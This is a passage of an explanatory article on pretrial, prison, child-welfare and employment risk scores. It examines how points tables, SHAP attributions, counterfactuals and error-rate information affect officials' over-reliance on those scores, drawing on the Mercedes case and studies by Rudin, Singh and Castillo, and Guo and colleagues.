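# Explanations of Risk Scores in Public Decisions and Over-reliance on Them

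## Risk scores, the officials who use them, and what over-reliance means

A risk-prediction tool is a statistical model or points table that estimates how likely a person or case is to have a specified bad outcome, such as a missed court date, a new arrest or a year without work. Judges, prison staff, child protection workers and employment counsellors consult these tools before making decisions about individuals. They see a risk score (a number or a category) and sometimes an explanation, which is information about how the tool arrived at the score. In almost all of these settings, the official makes the final decision. Researchers have therefore asked whether explanations help officials notice a wrong score or mostly make them more willing to follow any score, and how this affects the people being assessed.

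### One defendant and two assessments

The Public Safety Assessment (PSA) is a points table used in American criminal cases at the hearing where a judge decides whether a newly arrested person waits for trial in jail or outside it. *A Revalidation Study of Bernalillo County's Public Safety Assessment* reports that Arnold Ventures, a philanthropic organisation, built the PSA from about 750,000 cases in 300 jurisdictions. It uses nine facts: age at arrest, whether the current charge is violent, any charge already pending, prior misdemeanour convictions, prior felony convictions, prior violent convictions, missed court dates in the past two years, older missed court dates, and any past sentence to incarceration. The *Public Safety Assessment Scoring Manual* (2022), published by Advancing Pretrial Policy and Research, the initiative that helps courts adopt the tool, allows staff to take these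 facts only from administrative records, never from an interview. The PSA produces a failure-to-appear score and a new-arrest score, each from 1 to 6, and a yes-or-no flag for a raised risk of arrest for a violent offence.

Jonathan Mercedes went through this process twice in Camden, New Jersey, in the summer of 2017, and his case reached the New Jersey Supreme Court as *State v. Jonathan Mercedes* (2018). In July the authorities charged him with aggravated assault and weapons offences over a road-rage shooting. Police found him on 4 August, arrested him on a warrant for those charges, searched the car he was driving and recovered 349 bags of heroin. Four days later, a second complaint charged him with drug offences.

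Pretrial staff prepared one assessment for each complaint. The points table in Advancing Pretrial Policy and Research's *Public Safety Assessment* (2020) reproduces the defendant's results if we assume he had a past jail sentence. The court's account of his record does not mention one, but without it both new-arrest scores would be one step lower.

| Entry in the record | Failure to appear | New arrest | Violence |
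|---|---|---|---|
| Prior convictions, misdemeanour and felony level | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| One prior violent conviction | – | 1 | 1 |
| One missed court date in the past two years | 2 | 1 | – |
| Eight older missed court dates | 1 | – | – |
| Past jail sentence (inferred) | – | 2 | – |
| Shooting case: add violent current charge | – | – | 2 |
| Result in the shooting case | 4 points, score 4 | 6 points, score 4 | 4 points, flag |
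| Drug case: add pending charge instead | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| Result in the drug case | 5 points, score 5 | 9 points, score 6 | 3 points, no flag |

In the drug case, staff had entered the shooting as a pending charge. That one entry took the new-arrest score from 4 to 6.

A matrix then converts the scores into a recommendation. *If it didn't happen, why would I change my decision?* (Yacoby, Green and colleagues, 2022) describes how local courts, prosecutors and public defenders choose the matrix's contents together, so the same pair of scores can lead to different recommendations in different places. Under New Jersey Courts' *Pretrial Release Recommendation Decision Making Framework (DMF)* (2024), a 6 on either scale produces a recommendation against release for anyone whose charge is serious enough to permit detention. A 4 on both scales produces a recommendation of release with a monthly phone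 call and a monthly meeting. That version is later than Mercedes's hearing, but the trial judge read the 2017 framework in much the same way. He remarked that without the pending charge, the recommendation in the drug case would have been release.

Both assessments recommended against release. At the hearing, Mercedes's lawyer called the numbers in the drug case "almost like double-dipping". The judge agreed that the pending-charge entry was misleading, because Mercedes had not been on release at the time of the second arrest. He also doubted the evidence in both cases and ordered release, with contact every two weeks in person and by phone. This was an override, an official's decision to depart from the tool's score or recommendation.

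The state appealed. In May 2018 the New Jersey Supreme Court confirmed that the entry was a mistake, because the shooting charges met none of the conditions that define a pending charge. But it found fault with much of the judge's other reasoning. The judge had counted two drug convictions as one, made little of nine missed court dates, and discounted evidence because of doubts about an informant that should have been left to a later stage of the case. The court sent the matter back and left the release on hold. The judge's override therefore corrected a mistaken entry but also included several judgements that the higher court thought poor. The points table gives eight old failures to appear the same single point as one, so a judge who looks beyond the score can consider information it leaves out, but can also underrate that information, as this judge apparently did.

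He could find the bad entry because the assessment listed it. Under Advancing Pretrial Policy and Research's *PSA Requirements* (2022), every report must show the results for all nine factors beside the scores, but many other tools give officials much less information.

### Four other tools

COMPAS, a commercial tool from Northpointe (now Equivant), rates people's risk of reoffending from 1 to 10. Courts and correctional agencies in several American states have used it. The company treats the formula as a trade secret. In 2016, the news organisation ProPublica published COMPAS scores and criminal records from Broward County, Florida, and researchers have based many experiments on this data.

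Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, introduced the Allegheny Family Screening Tool in 2016. When someone reports suspected child abuse or neglect, the tool uses county records to produce a score from 1 to 20 that reflects the chance that the county will later remove the child from home. A call screener sees the score and decides with a supervisor whether to investigate.

The Catalan prison service has used RisCanvi since 2009. RisCanvi rates prisoners as low, medium or high risk for outcomes including violent reoffending, self-harm and violence in prison. The ratings inform decisions about leave and parole. Prison professionals supply the inputs and can change the resulting level.

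Public employment services in several European countries estimate how likely a newly registered jobseeker is to stay out of work for a long period, often a year. Counsellors use the result to decide who gets training or more frequent appointments. A high score can therefore lead to help for a jobseeker, whereas in a bail court it can send a defendant to jail. As a result, errors in the same direction, such as scores that are too high, harm different people in the two settings.

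### What a prediction leaves undecided

The New Jersey Supreme Court heard Hassan Travis's appeal together with Mercedes's. Travis had the lowest possible scores, 1 for failure to appear and 1 for new arrest, and had no convictions or missed court dates. The recommendation under the state's framework was still against release because he was charged with first-degree robbery, and the trial court detained him. The Supreme Court used the case to revise its rule so that a recommendation based only on the type of charge can no longer justify detention by itself, except for murder and crimes that carry a life sentence. Judges can still detain people with the lowest scores on other grounds. In October 2024, the Appellate Division of the New Jersey Superior Court left one such decision in place in *State of New Jersey v. Sean M. Higgins*, where the defendant had scores of 1 and 1 and no flag.

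A judge who does this may still think the score is accurate. Green and Chen (2021), in *Algorithmic Risk Assessments Can Alter Human Decision-Making Processes in High-Stakes Government Contexts*, separate two steps that officials and lawmakers often treat as one. In the risk-prediction step, an official estimates how likely the bad outcome is. In the decision step, she weighs that likelihood against other considerations, such as a defendant's liberty, the cost of staffing phone calls and meetings, or, when the government lends money for home repairs, the aim of supporting poorer applicants. Accuracy is a sensible test of the prediction, but it can't determine how much risk is worth accepting to keep an unconvicted person out of jail. Green and Chen worry that showing officials a score will draw their attention to risk and change how they weigh it against other considerations, which would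 change policy without legislative debate.

The boundary between the two steps is disputed. New Jersey's framework includes recommendations against release and automatically raises the monitoring level for certain charges. Advancing Pretrial Policy and Research's *Promoting Success* holds that a matrix should never include detention, and its *Responsible Use of the PSA* rejects automatic increases based on the severity of the charge. But the organisation's *Guide to the Release Conditions Matrix* accepts that many jurisdictions add guidance for serious violent charges, because a first-time defendant facing such a charge will score very low.

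Counts of overrides are hard to interpret as a measure of reliance. A judge may depart from a recommendation because she disbelieves the prediction, or because she believes it but gives liberty more weight than the matrix does. Only the first reason bears on whether she relies on the tool too much or too little, and the court file may not show which reason she had.

### Following a score, and the reasons for it

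Over-reliance means following the tool when it is wrong, under-reliance means rejecting it when it is right, and appropriate reliance means avoiding both. These definitions need a standard for "wrong", which a risk score does not provide. The Advancing Pretrial Policy and Research guide reports that people who scored 1 on the PSA had a success rate of about 90% in the jurisdictions where researchers developed and validated it. Roughly one in ten people with the lowest score therefore failed, but their failures do not show that the scores were mistaken. Experimenters commonly set a standard by turning the score into a yes-or-no prediction and checking it against what happened, or by planting an error themselves. Mercedes's case was unusually clear because the error was in an input and a court could settle it by applying a definition.

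The term "over-reliance" describes a result without specifying its cause. One possible cause is automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc (2022), in *Human-AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision-Making*, trace the idea to studies of aviation and healthcare, which attribute it partly to a belief that automated systems are superior and partly to reluctance to do demanding mental work. Their own test is stricter than the general definition because it measures whether people are more likely to follow an algorithm than a human expert who gives the same advice against the same contrary evidence. An official who defers equally to both would show no automation bias on that test, even if she followed many wrong scores.

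Selective adherence means following the tool mainly when it agrees with what one already believes. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc focus on stereotypes. For example, an official might accept a high score for a member of a distrusted minority but question the same score for someone else. Her overall rate of agreement with the tool might look normal, and a researcher would see this difference only by splitting the cases by group.

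In both patterns the official misjudges the case or fails to examine it. Conformity, by contrast, means agreeing with a score because disagreement is burdensome or conspicuous, whatever one thinks of the score. In New Jersey, a court that departs from the recommendation must explain why. A tired judge at the end of a long list might think a score is too high and still let it stand, though nothing in the Mercedes ruling suggests that this happened there. Such a judge has not misjudged the defendant, but to an observer her decision would look the same as automation bias. She would learn nothing new from an explanation that exposed the flaw in the score, and she would need protection or time to act on what she already knew.

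Domination concerns the person being scored. People are dominated when they are subject to a power they cannot control or contest, even if its holder does not use it against them. Suppose that Mercedes had faced a tool with secret inputs and a judge who owed him no reasons, and that the judge had released him on a whim. Even if the judge made no error, Mercedes would still have depended on a power he could not challenge. Greater accuracy alone does not solve this problem, and philosophers disagree about what would.

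### Why accuracy and over-reliance need separate figures

Over-reliance can grow while decisions improve, as an invented example shows. A tool gives yes-or-no answers and is right in 70 of 100 cases. An official sees the tool's answer in every case before deciding, at first without explanations and then with them. Because only two answers are possible, she decides correctly whenever she follows a right answer or rejects a wrong one.

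| | Without explanations | With explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Right outputs followed, of 70 | 63 | 67 |
| Wrong outputs followed, of 30 | 24 | 27 |
| Correct decisions, of 100 | 63 + 6 = 69 | 67 + 3 = 70 |
| Over-reliance | 24/30 = 80% | 27/30 = 90% |
| Under-reliance | 7/70 = 10% | 3/70 = about 4% |

Accuracy has risen by one case in 100 and over-reliance by ten percentage points. A study that published only one of these figures could present the explanations as a modest success or a failure, depending on which it chose. Readers need both to see that the official now follows the tool in 94 cases, up from 87.

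She also has not become better at telling right outputs from wrong ones. Without explanations, she rejected 13 outputs, of which seven were right and six wrong. With explanations, she accepted seven of those 13, four right and three wrong. If she had picked the seven at random, she would on average have accepted 3.8 right outputs and 3.2 wrong ones. Her one extra correct decision is therefore about what one would expect if she only deferred more often, since the tool was right in seven of the 13 cases she used to reject. She makes 70 correct decisions, no more than the tool would have made without her, which is a problem if her job is to catch its mistakes.

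Four people in those cases get a correct decision instead of a wrong one, and three get the reverse, which the totals do not show. Whether the change is an improvement depends on what the errors are, since a needless month in jail is more serious than a needless training course.

People who call for explanations usually want them either to help officials find errors or to help affected people contest decisions. Yacoby and colleagues describe the first hope as a main motive for research on explanations. In Mercedes's hearing, a single line on a form served both purposes, because his lawyer attacked the pending-charge entry and the judge set it aside. But an explanation can serve one purpose without serving the other. It may give a defence lawyer an argument even if it doesn't change how much the judge relies on the score. An explanation that makes a screener more accurate can't help a family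 contest the decision if they never see it.

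## How a risk score is explained, and what the explanation leaves out

A PSA report lists every entry behind the scores, as Mercedes's did. With other tools, officials may get a list of influential inputs, a statement of what would have changed the score, or only background on the tool's data and error rates. These explanations suit different questions, but Amarasinghe, Rodolfa and colleagues (2020), in *Explainable Machine Learning for Public Policy*, criticize most methods for having generic goals and no clear intended user.

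### Points tables

When a risk score comes from a points table, the calculation is the explanation. Staff look up the points for each fact, add them and convert the total into a score. The PSA's developers gave more points to factors with a stronger relationship to the outcome, according to Advancing Pretrial Policy and Research's *How the PSA Works*. An official who has the entries and the table can show how the facts produced the score and can redo the sum to check it.

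Converting points to scores loses some detail. Totals on the new-arrest scale run from 0 to 13, according to a fact sheet on the tool from Stanford Law School (2019). In the conversion table from Advancing Pretrial Policy and Research, every total from 9 to 13 becomes a score of 6, so Mercedes, who had 9 points in the drug case, got the same score as someone with 13. Kentucky uses a version that replaces the numbers with levels such as low, moderate and high.

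A score of 6 is also not a probability, although some tables give the probability for each score. *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018) reprints a five-line table for the risk of arrest within three years of release. An age of 18 to 24 and a prior arrest for breaking a local ordinance each add a point, and an age of 40 or more subtracts one. A total of 0 means a risk of 26.9%, 1 means 50.0% and 2 means 73.1%. A 23-year-old whose only prior arrest was for breaking a local ordinance would score 2. A computer chose the lines and points from data, but the table is an interpretable model, which means it is simple enough for a person to follow the whole calculation.

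### Feature attribution

Many newer tools combine dozens of inputs in ways nobody could follow on paper. Feature attribution explains such a score by giving each input a share of it. *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) introduced SHAP, the common method. SHAP uses the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a team's winnings among its members, and treats the inputs as the team and the prediction as the winnings.

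Write *F* for the full set of inputs and *v*(*S*) for the prediction when only the inputs in the group *S* are available. The share of input *i* is

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq F \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(|F|-|S|-1)!}{|F|!}\,\bigl[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\bigr]$$

The term in square brackets is the change in the prediction when input *i* is added to the group *S*. If the inputs are added one at a time, the fraction is the proportion of all possible orders in which exactly the members of *S* come before *i*. The share is therefore the input's average contribution over all orders.

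Suppose a hypothetical tool has two inputs, prior arrest and age. It predicts a risk of 0.20 given no information about the defendant, 0.35 given only a prior arrest, 0.30 given only young age, and 0.55 given both.

| Order of adding the inputs | Prior arrest adds | Young age adds |
|---|---|---|
| Arrest first | 0.35 − 0.20 = 0.15 | 0.55 − 0.35 = 0.20 |
| Age first | 0.55 − 0.30 = 0.25 | 0.30 − 0.20 = 0.10 |
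| Average, which is the share | 0.20 | 0.15 |

The shares sum to 0.35, the whole rise from 0.20 to 0.55. Lundberg and Lee prove that only Shapley values have this property together with two others: a missing input gets no share, and an input's share never falls when a change to the model makes that input contribute more.

An official could easily misread the 0.20 as the effect of the arrest entry. If a clerk withdrew that entry as unreliable, leaving only the age, the prediction would fall by 0.25, from 0.55 to 0.30. If the clerk replaced it with a confirmed "no prior arrest", the prediction might fall further, by an amount that cannot be worked out from the shares. Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues (2020) make the general point in *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* that the effect of changing one input is only one of the many figures averaged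 to give that input's share.

Officials rarely see the full list of shares. *Explainability's Gain is Optimality's Loss?* (Wan, Belo and Zejnilović, 2022) describes a European employment agency whose model used 95 inputs. For a high-risk jobseeker, counsellors saw the six inputs that had raised the prediction most, and for a medium-risk jobseeker, three that had raised it and three that had lowered it. Such a list helps show which facts moved the person's score away from the average, but the six shares need not add up to the whole difference, so the counsellor loses the property that makes Shapley values attractive. With 95 inputs, the Shapley formula also runs over about 4 × 10²⁸ groups of inputs, so software has to approximate or use shortcuts that work for particular types of model.

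### Counterfactual explanations

A counterfactual explanation names a small change in the inputs that would have changed the output. Yacoby and colleagues give the standard formula:

$$x^{*} = \underset{x'}{\arg\min}\; d(x, x') \quad \text{subject to} \quad f(x') = y'$$

Here *x* is the person's actual record, *f* is the tool, *y′* is the alternative output of interest and *d* measures the distance between two records. The formula picks the record nearest to *x* among all those that would have produced *y′*.

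For the PSA, Yacoby and colleagues could go through every possible combination of the nine factors. They kept the combinations that were internally consistent, differed from the real record by one edit and led to a different recommendation. The same procedure works for the scores. In Mercedes's drug case, deleting the pending charge brings the new-arrest score back from 6 to 4. Deleting either the recent missed court date or the prior violent conviction instead would leave him with 8 points and a score of 5.

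A judge who saw these edits would learn that Mercedes was at the very bottom of the top band. For someone with 13 points, no single edit would lower the score, because no entry is worth more than three points. Counterfactuals thus help show how close a case was to a different result, which the score alone does not show. They are not evidence that any entry is wrong. At first, the judges whom Yacoby and colleagues interviewed mistook the edits for real changes to the defendant.

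Finding the nearest counterfactual also requires someone to decide whether one fewer conviction is a smaller change than three more years of age, and a different decision can produce a different explanation. Rudin objects that the smallest change may differ from person to person, which makes it hard for an official to combine a counterfactual with facts the tool lacks. Many counterfactuals are useless as advice to the person scored because they involve changes that person cannot make, such as undoing a conviction.

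### General information about the tool

Officials can also learn where the tool's data came from, how accurate the tool is overall and which errors it tends to make. This information is the same in every case, and it can be imprecise. For example, the Laura and John Arnold Foundation (2016), now Arnold Ventures, reported that the PSA was developed from 1.5 million cases, twice the number given in the Bernalillo County study, though the two figures may count different things.

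Error rates are more useful. Singh and Castillo (2026), in *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment*, checked RisCanvi's predictions for 1,881 people who left Catalan prisons in 2019. Within five years, 29% returned to prison to serve a sentence for a new crime, which the study counted as reoffending. Treated as a yes-or-no prediction, RisCanvi missed 84.3% of the people who reoffended and wrongly flagged 5.2% of those who did not.

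RisCanvi's overall accuracy was 71.5%, barely higher than the roughly 71% that would come from predicting "will not return" for everybody. By these rates, someone the tool did not flag had about a 27% chance of returning, only slightly below the average, while someone it flagged had about a 55% chance. Prison staff who knew this would take little reassurance from the absence of a flag. They still could not tell which unflagged prisoners the tool had got wrong, because general information helps people decide how far to trust a tool overall, not whether it is right about a particular person.

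### What the shares depend on

Feature attribution has attracted the most technical criticism, partly because its numbers look precise. An input's share depends on which other inputs the developers included. Kumar and colleagues work out what happens when a model receives the same fact twice. Suppose the invented tool above also records whether the defendant left school recently, and in its data this always coincides with young age. Every prediction stays the same, but the attribution now divides the rise of 0.35 among three inputs. The last row of the table applies Kumar and colleagues' formulas to an input that duplicates the arrest instead, such as a jail booking.

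| Inputs | Prior arrest | Young age | Duplicate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arrest and age | 0.20 | 0.15 | – |
| With a duplicate of age | 0.217 | 0.067 | 0.067 |
| With a duplicate of the arrest | 0.092 | 0.167 | 0.092 |

In the last row, young age moves to the top of the list, although no defendant's risk has changed. Exact duplicates are unusual, but many inputs in administrative records partly overlap. If a screen shows only six inputs, a fact that the developers recorded in several overlapping ways could be missing from it. Wan and colleagues point out that a legally protected characteristic could look unimportant, because part of its share would go to other inputs that depend on it.

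Correlation between inputs causes a second difficulty when the software needs a prediction from age alone. The software can average over people of that age, but then an input that the model does not use may receive a share only because it is correlated with one that the model does use. Or it can combine the age with arrest histories from the whole population, which produces impossible people, such as a 19-year-old with a 20-year-old conviction. The training data contained no such people, yet the model's output for them affects the shares. Kumar and colleagues regard both options as seriously flawed.

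*The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) proves that even exact Shapley values can assign importance to an irrelevant input and none to a relevant one. It does not show how often this happens in the tools that courts and agencies use.

Another weakness is that SHAP measures each feature's contribution from the average prediction, which may not match any person's prediction. If two-thirds of defendants have a predicted risk of 0.05 and the rest have 0.50, the average is 0.20, but no defendant has that predicted risk. A judge who reads that young age "added 0.15" will probably compare the defendant with the people she usually sees, who may be very different from the average in the tool's data.

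An attribution shows how an input affected the model's score. Perhaps the most natural mistake is to read it as showing what causes the outcome. Wan and colleagues give the example of a jobseeker aged 56 or over whose age appears among the reasons for a high-risk prediction. Age raised the score, but it may not cause this jobseeker to stay out of work, because the model may have picked up something that is only correlated with age. A counsellor who takes age to be the cause could choose the wrong kind of help.

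Even when an input does influence the score, a large share does not show how the score would change if the input changed further. Kumar and colleagues construct a one-input model in which a person with the highest possible output has a large positive share, even though raising the input further would lower the output. Singh and Castillo conclude that prisons' rehabilitation programmes should rely on models that predict the programmes' effects, which RisCanvi does not do.

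Specialists also make these errors. Kumar and colleagues cite research in which many data scientists misunderstood SHAP's output and still used it to decide whether a model was ready to deploy. People can also design explanations to mislead.

### When equally accurate models disagree

Even a perfectly faithful explanation describes only one model. Developers could often have built other models that were just as accurate but scored some people differently. Researchers call this model multiplicity.

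Singh and Castillo used data on 17,542 releases from Catalan prisons between 2010 and 2019. For each release, they had the 43 inputs that RisCanvi uses, such as age at the start of criminal activity and level of education. They searched by computer for points tables that predicted a return to prison and in which a worse entry could never lower the score. Starting from ten solutions, the computer then searched for tables that were nearly as accurate but had smaller gaps in error rates between groups defined by age, sex and nationality. It found 78 tables whose training error was within one percentage point of that of the best starting solution.

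They compared the tables on the people released in 2019. Two tables drawn at random gave a person the same label 91% of the time. All 78 gave the same label to nearly 70% of people, so for about 30% the label depended on the choice of table. Even for that 30%, usually only a minority of tables differed from the rest. A typical minority of about 14 tables would account for both the 91% and the 30%. Most of the people whose label depended on the table had totals near the cut-off.

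The points for each input varied greatly between tables, even where the labels matched, so two tables could put the same prisoner in the same category for different reasons. Staff who had one table could follow every step of its calculation correctly without knowing that an equally good table would have given other reasons, or even the opposite label.

Singh and Castillo find their result fairly reassuring, because the tables could in theory have disagreed much more, as similar models often did in earlier work on COMPAS data. They suggest that their extra requirements may have ruled out many models that would have disagreed. But they searched only points tables, in one prison system and within a time limit, and adding more equally accurate models to the 78 could raise the contested 30% or leave it unchanged, never lower it.

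When the tables disagree about a prisoner, Singh and Castillo propose using whichever gives the lowest risk. Compared with the average points table from their initial search, this reduced the share of people wrongly flagged among those who did not return from 43.0% to 27.8%, but raised the share missed among those who did from 17.0% to 31.1%. Among the 1,881 people in the test, there were about 200 fewer false alarms and nearly 80 more misses. Singh and Castillo defend this on the legal principle that doubt should favour the accused, and they limit the proposal to punitive decisions.

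### Whether agencies need complex models at all

Rudin thinks that public bodies should use interpretable models for high-stakes decisions, which would avoid most of these problems. She objects to black boxes, models that are too complicated for anyone to understand or that their owners keep secret. She argues that a separate explanation of a black box cannot be completely faithful, because if it were, the agency could use the explanation instead of the model. An explanation that matches the model in 90% of cases is wrong in the other 10%, and an official cannot tell which cases those are.

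Rudin uses ProPublica's analysis of COMPAS as an example. The journalists fitted a simple model that included race to COMPAS scores and concluded that the scores depended on race. Rudin replies that COMPAS may depend on race only through its correlation with age and criminal history, so the simple model could imitate the scores without describing how COMPAS calculates them. This objection is strongest against explanations that imitate a model. It applies less to exact Shapley values, which add up to the model's own output but have the problems that Kumar and colleagues describe.

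Her other arguments concern daily use. COMPAS does not consider how serious the current offence is, and a judge who does not know this cannot tell whether to adjust for it. COMPAS also needs more than 130 pieces of information. If staff mistype 1% of them and the errors are independent, about 73% of assessments will contain an error. The PSA has nine entries, so the same error rate would affect about 9% of assessments, and a lawyer could check all nine entries during a hearing.

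All this matters more because interpretable models can be as accurate as other models. Rudin calls it a myth that accuracy must be traded for interpretability, at least for records with meaningful entries such as age and number of arrests. On the Broward County data, a model with three rules did as well as COMPAS. It predicts an arrest within two years for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, and for anyone with more than three. Brookings' *The tensions between explainable AI and good public policy* (2020) takes the common view that there is often a trade-off between performance and explainability, particularly in deep learning.

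That result is embarrassing for a commercial product, but it does not show whether simple models can generally match complex ones. Rudin herself says that experts designed COMPAS by hand and that it would be interpretable if the company published it. A fair test would compare simple models with the best complex ones on the same data. Rudin cites research on reoffending in which the two performed about equally well. She says she has never encountered a high-stakes problem that needed a black box, though she accepts that one may exist.

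Bell, Solano-Kamaiko and colleagues (2022), in *It's Just Not That Simple*, compared black-box and interpretable models on two public policy problems. They left out criminal justice because they considered only problems where they thought using a well-designed model was ethical. One dataset covered 1,044 Portuguese school students, some of whom would fail their final year. The other covered 21,613 house sales in King County, Washington, where tax assessors need to know which houses are worth inspecting. In both, the best black-box model beat the best interpretable model by less than one percentage point in overall accuracy.

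The results changed when they assumed that the agency could act on only a quarter of cases and measured what share of the top quarter were correct choices. For the students, the best black-box and interpretable models tied at 77%. For the houses, the best black box reached 85% and the best interpretable model 78%, a difference of about 380 correct inspections over a quarter of the dataset. Many agencies ration help this way, so comparing overall accuracy could hide a loss that matters to them.

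A more recent comparison in criminal justice uses the RisCanvi data. An outside audit had recommended replacing RisCanvi with CatBoost, a method that combines many decision trees. Singh and Castillo trained CatBoost and their initial points tables on the same releases and compared their balanced accuracy, the average of the success rates for people who returned and people who did not. CatBoost scored 70.7% and the points tables 70.0%. CatBoost missed fewer returners (12.1% against 17.0%) but wrongly flagged more non-returners (46.6% against 43.0%). Both methods were restricted so that worse entries could never lower the score, and the test therefore does not show what an unrestricted black box could achieve.

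Rudin proposes a rule that no agency may use a black box for certain high-stakes decisions if an interpretable model performs equally well. On the evidence so far, the rule would cover many tools that work from ordinary records. But the housing data show that whether a model performs "equally well" can depend on how performance is measured. Rudin also concedes that good interpretable models take more computing time and expertise to build, and many organisations have nobody who can build them.

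People may also fail to understand a model that is simple enough to read. Bell and colleagues surveyed 168 people who worked in education and 168 who worked in real estate. Each participant saw one black box, with or without SHAP, and one interpretable model, either a linear formula or a decision tree. They tried to predict each model's output and name its most important input. Participants did no better with the interpretable models and found them more confusing. Some misunderstood the question about the most important input, so the result for that question is weak, and nobody had to find a mistake in a score. But the decision trees did mislead participants, who often chose the input at the top of the tree whether or not it was the most important.

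## When an explanation should improve a decision

Participants in Bell and colleagues' study misread models that were simple enough to follow. We start with someone who never misreads anything to see what an explanation could offer at best.

### What an ideal user would gain

Guo, Ustun and Hullman (2025), in *Explanations are a Means to an End*, describe such a person with decision theory. She sees the facts of the case and the tool's prediction, knows how often each combination of the two goes with each outcome, and always takes the action with the best expected result. If *V* stands for everything she sees, her expected result is

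$$R_V = \mathbb{E}_{v}\Bigl[\max_{a}\; \mathbb{E}\bigl[u(a,s) \mid V=v\bigr]\Bigr]$$

where *s* is the outcome, *a* is her action and *u*(*a*, *s*) is the value of that action when that outcome occurs. For case facts *X*, a prediction *Ŷ* and an explanation *Z*, Guo and colleagues prove that

$$R_{X,\hat{Y},Z} = R_{X,\hat{Y}}$$

so the explanation is worth nothing to her. Software computes the explanation from the facts and the prediction, and anyone who has both could in principle work it out herself. Take the invented two-input tool from the discussion of SHAP. Every young defendant with a prior arrest gets a prediction of 0.55 and shares of 0.20 and 0.15. Those who will be arrested again get the same shares as those who won't, so the shares cannot help her tell them apart. By the same reasoning, the score itself is worthless to her if she already has all the tool's inputs.

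An explanation can therefore help a real official only by making up for something that the official lacks and the ideal user has. For example, a counsellor cannot weigh 95 inputs in her head, and a list of six may direct her to facts she would have missed. A judge who sees many PSA reports may also learn that the tool counts eight old missed court dates no more than one, and can use that in later cases. The proof also assumes that the user knows which inputs the tool received. The judge in Mercedes's case knew about the shooting charge, but he needed the form to see that staff had entered it as pending.

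Experiments, including those in a meta-analysis cited by Guo and colleagues, have often found that explanations bring little benefit on average. Guo and colleagues propose three quantities to help find out why. Suppose that 40 of 100 jobseekers will still be out of work in a year and a counsellor has to predict which. Someone who knew only the total would predict "no" for everyone and be right 60 times. If an ideal user of the case files would be right 75 times, the difference of 15 is the theoretic value, the most that any explanation could add. If counsellors who see the score alone are already right 70 times, the human-complementary value is the remaining five cases, at most, that they could gain. The behavioural value is the effect of explanations in a randomised comparison of counsellors who get them with counsellors who do not. A gain of one case in 100 is small compared with the theoretic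 value of 15, but it is a fifth of what counsellors could still gain. These limits hold only if the files contain everything the counsellor knows, and she may have learned more by meeting the jobseeker.

The theoretic value can be small. In Singh and Castillo's test, RisCanvi was hardly more accurate than a prediction that no prisoner would return to prison. An ideal user might get more out of the same inputs, and the comparison would change if missing a prisoner who returns counted as worse than a false alarm. But when the inputs barely improve on predicting the same outcome for everyone, explaining them better won't help much either.

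### Following too often, or in the wrong cases

An official who falls short of the ideal may follow the tool too often or too rarely, or follow it at the right rate but in the wrong cases. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) separates these two errors. It counts only cases in which the tool disagrees with the official's own first judgement, because when they agree, we can't tell whether she relied on the tool. It defines reliance as the share of these disagreements in which she adopts the tool's answer.

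Suppose a tool and an official disagree on 100 yes-or-no predictions, so one of them is right each time. Eighty cases are ordinary, and the tool is right in 70% of them. The other 20 are unusual in some way that the file shows, and the tool is right in only 20% of those. Always following the tool gives 60 correct answers. The ideal user follows it in the ordinary cases, rejects it in the unusual ones and gets 72 right. The table gives average results for this user and for two officials.

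| | Ideal user | Official A | Official B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool followed, of 100 | 80 | 90 | 80 |
| Unusual cases among those rejected | 20 of 20 | 4 of 10 | 8 of 20 |
| Correct answers | 72 | 60 | 60 |
| Best possible at that rate of following | 72 | 66 | 72 |
| Lost by following at the wrong rate | 0 | 6 | 0 |
| Lost by following in the wrong cases | 0 | 6 | 12 |

Neither official does better than the tool alone, but they need different help. Official A follows the tool too often, and figures on its error rates might correct that. Official B already follows it at the right rate but needs to get better at recognising unusual cases. An explanation that only made the tool more or less persuasive would not help her.

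By the usual definition, even an ideal user can over-rely on a tool. In the example, she follows 24 of the 40 wrong answers, all in ordinary cases where following the tool was the better bet. Her over-reliance is therefore 60%, although nobody with the same information could do better. Guo and colleagues instead define over-reliance as following the tool more often than the ideal user would. Their method requires a record of what the person thought before she saw the score. Experimenters can ask for this, but a court file will rarely contain it.

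### The cost of checking

The ideal user thinks for free. Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, start from the fact that real people don't, and argue that over-reliance is often a choice. People compare the effort of checking the tool, or of doing the task alone, with the benefit of getting the answer right. In a simple version of this idea, checking is worthwhile when

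$$p \times d \times b > c$$

where *p* is the chance that the tool is wrong, *d* is the chance that a check would expose the error, *b* is the value of avoiding it and *c* is the cost of the check. Imagine an official who would spend ten minutes to avoid a wrong decision and whose tool is wrong 20% of the time. If a check exposes nine errors in ten, it is worth up to 1.8 minutes of her time. If it exposes one in 20, it is worth six seconds.

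Vasconcelos and colleagues tested the account with mazes. Participants chose which of four exits a maze led to, with advice from a simulated tool that was right 80% of the time. Some also saw the tool's route drawn on the maze, and when the tool was wrong, the route went through a wall. In the first study, with 340 people, the drawn route reduced over-reliance in the largest mazes, which took the most effort to solve alone. It made no clear difference in small mazes, as the researchers had predicted. It also made no clear difference in medium mazes, where they had expected it to help.

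Making the route harder to check removed the benefit. Participants who got it as written directions ("left, up, right") followed wrong advice more than those who saw it drawn, and about as much as those with no explanation. In a small follow-up, 15 participants saw the part of the route beyond the wall in blue, and none of them followed wrong advice. Participants also over-relied less when the bonus for each correct maze was 50 cents rather than one cent.

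These results suggest that over-reliance depends on time and incentives as well as the design of the screen, which makes it hard to treat as a fixed defect of human thinking. But in the mazes, anyone could see a line through a wall, and it was conclusive evidence of an error, so *d* was close to 1. A SHAP list may be quick to read, but if it exposes almost no errors, an official has little reason to study it, however much she cares about the decision.

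### Whether anyone can check a prediction about the future

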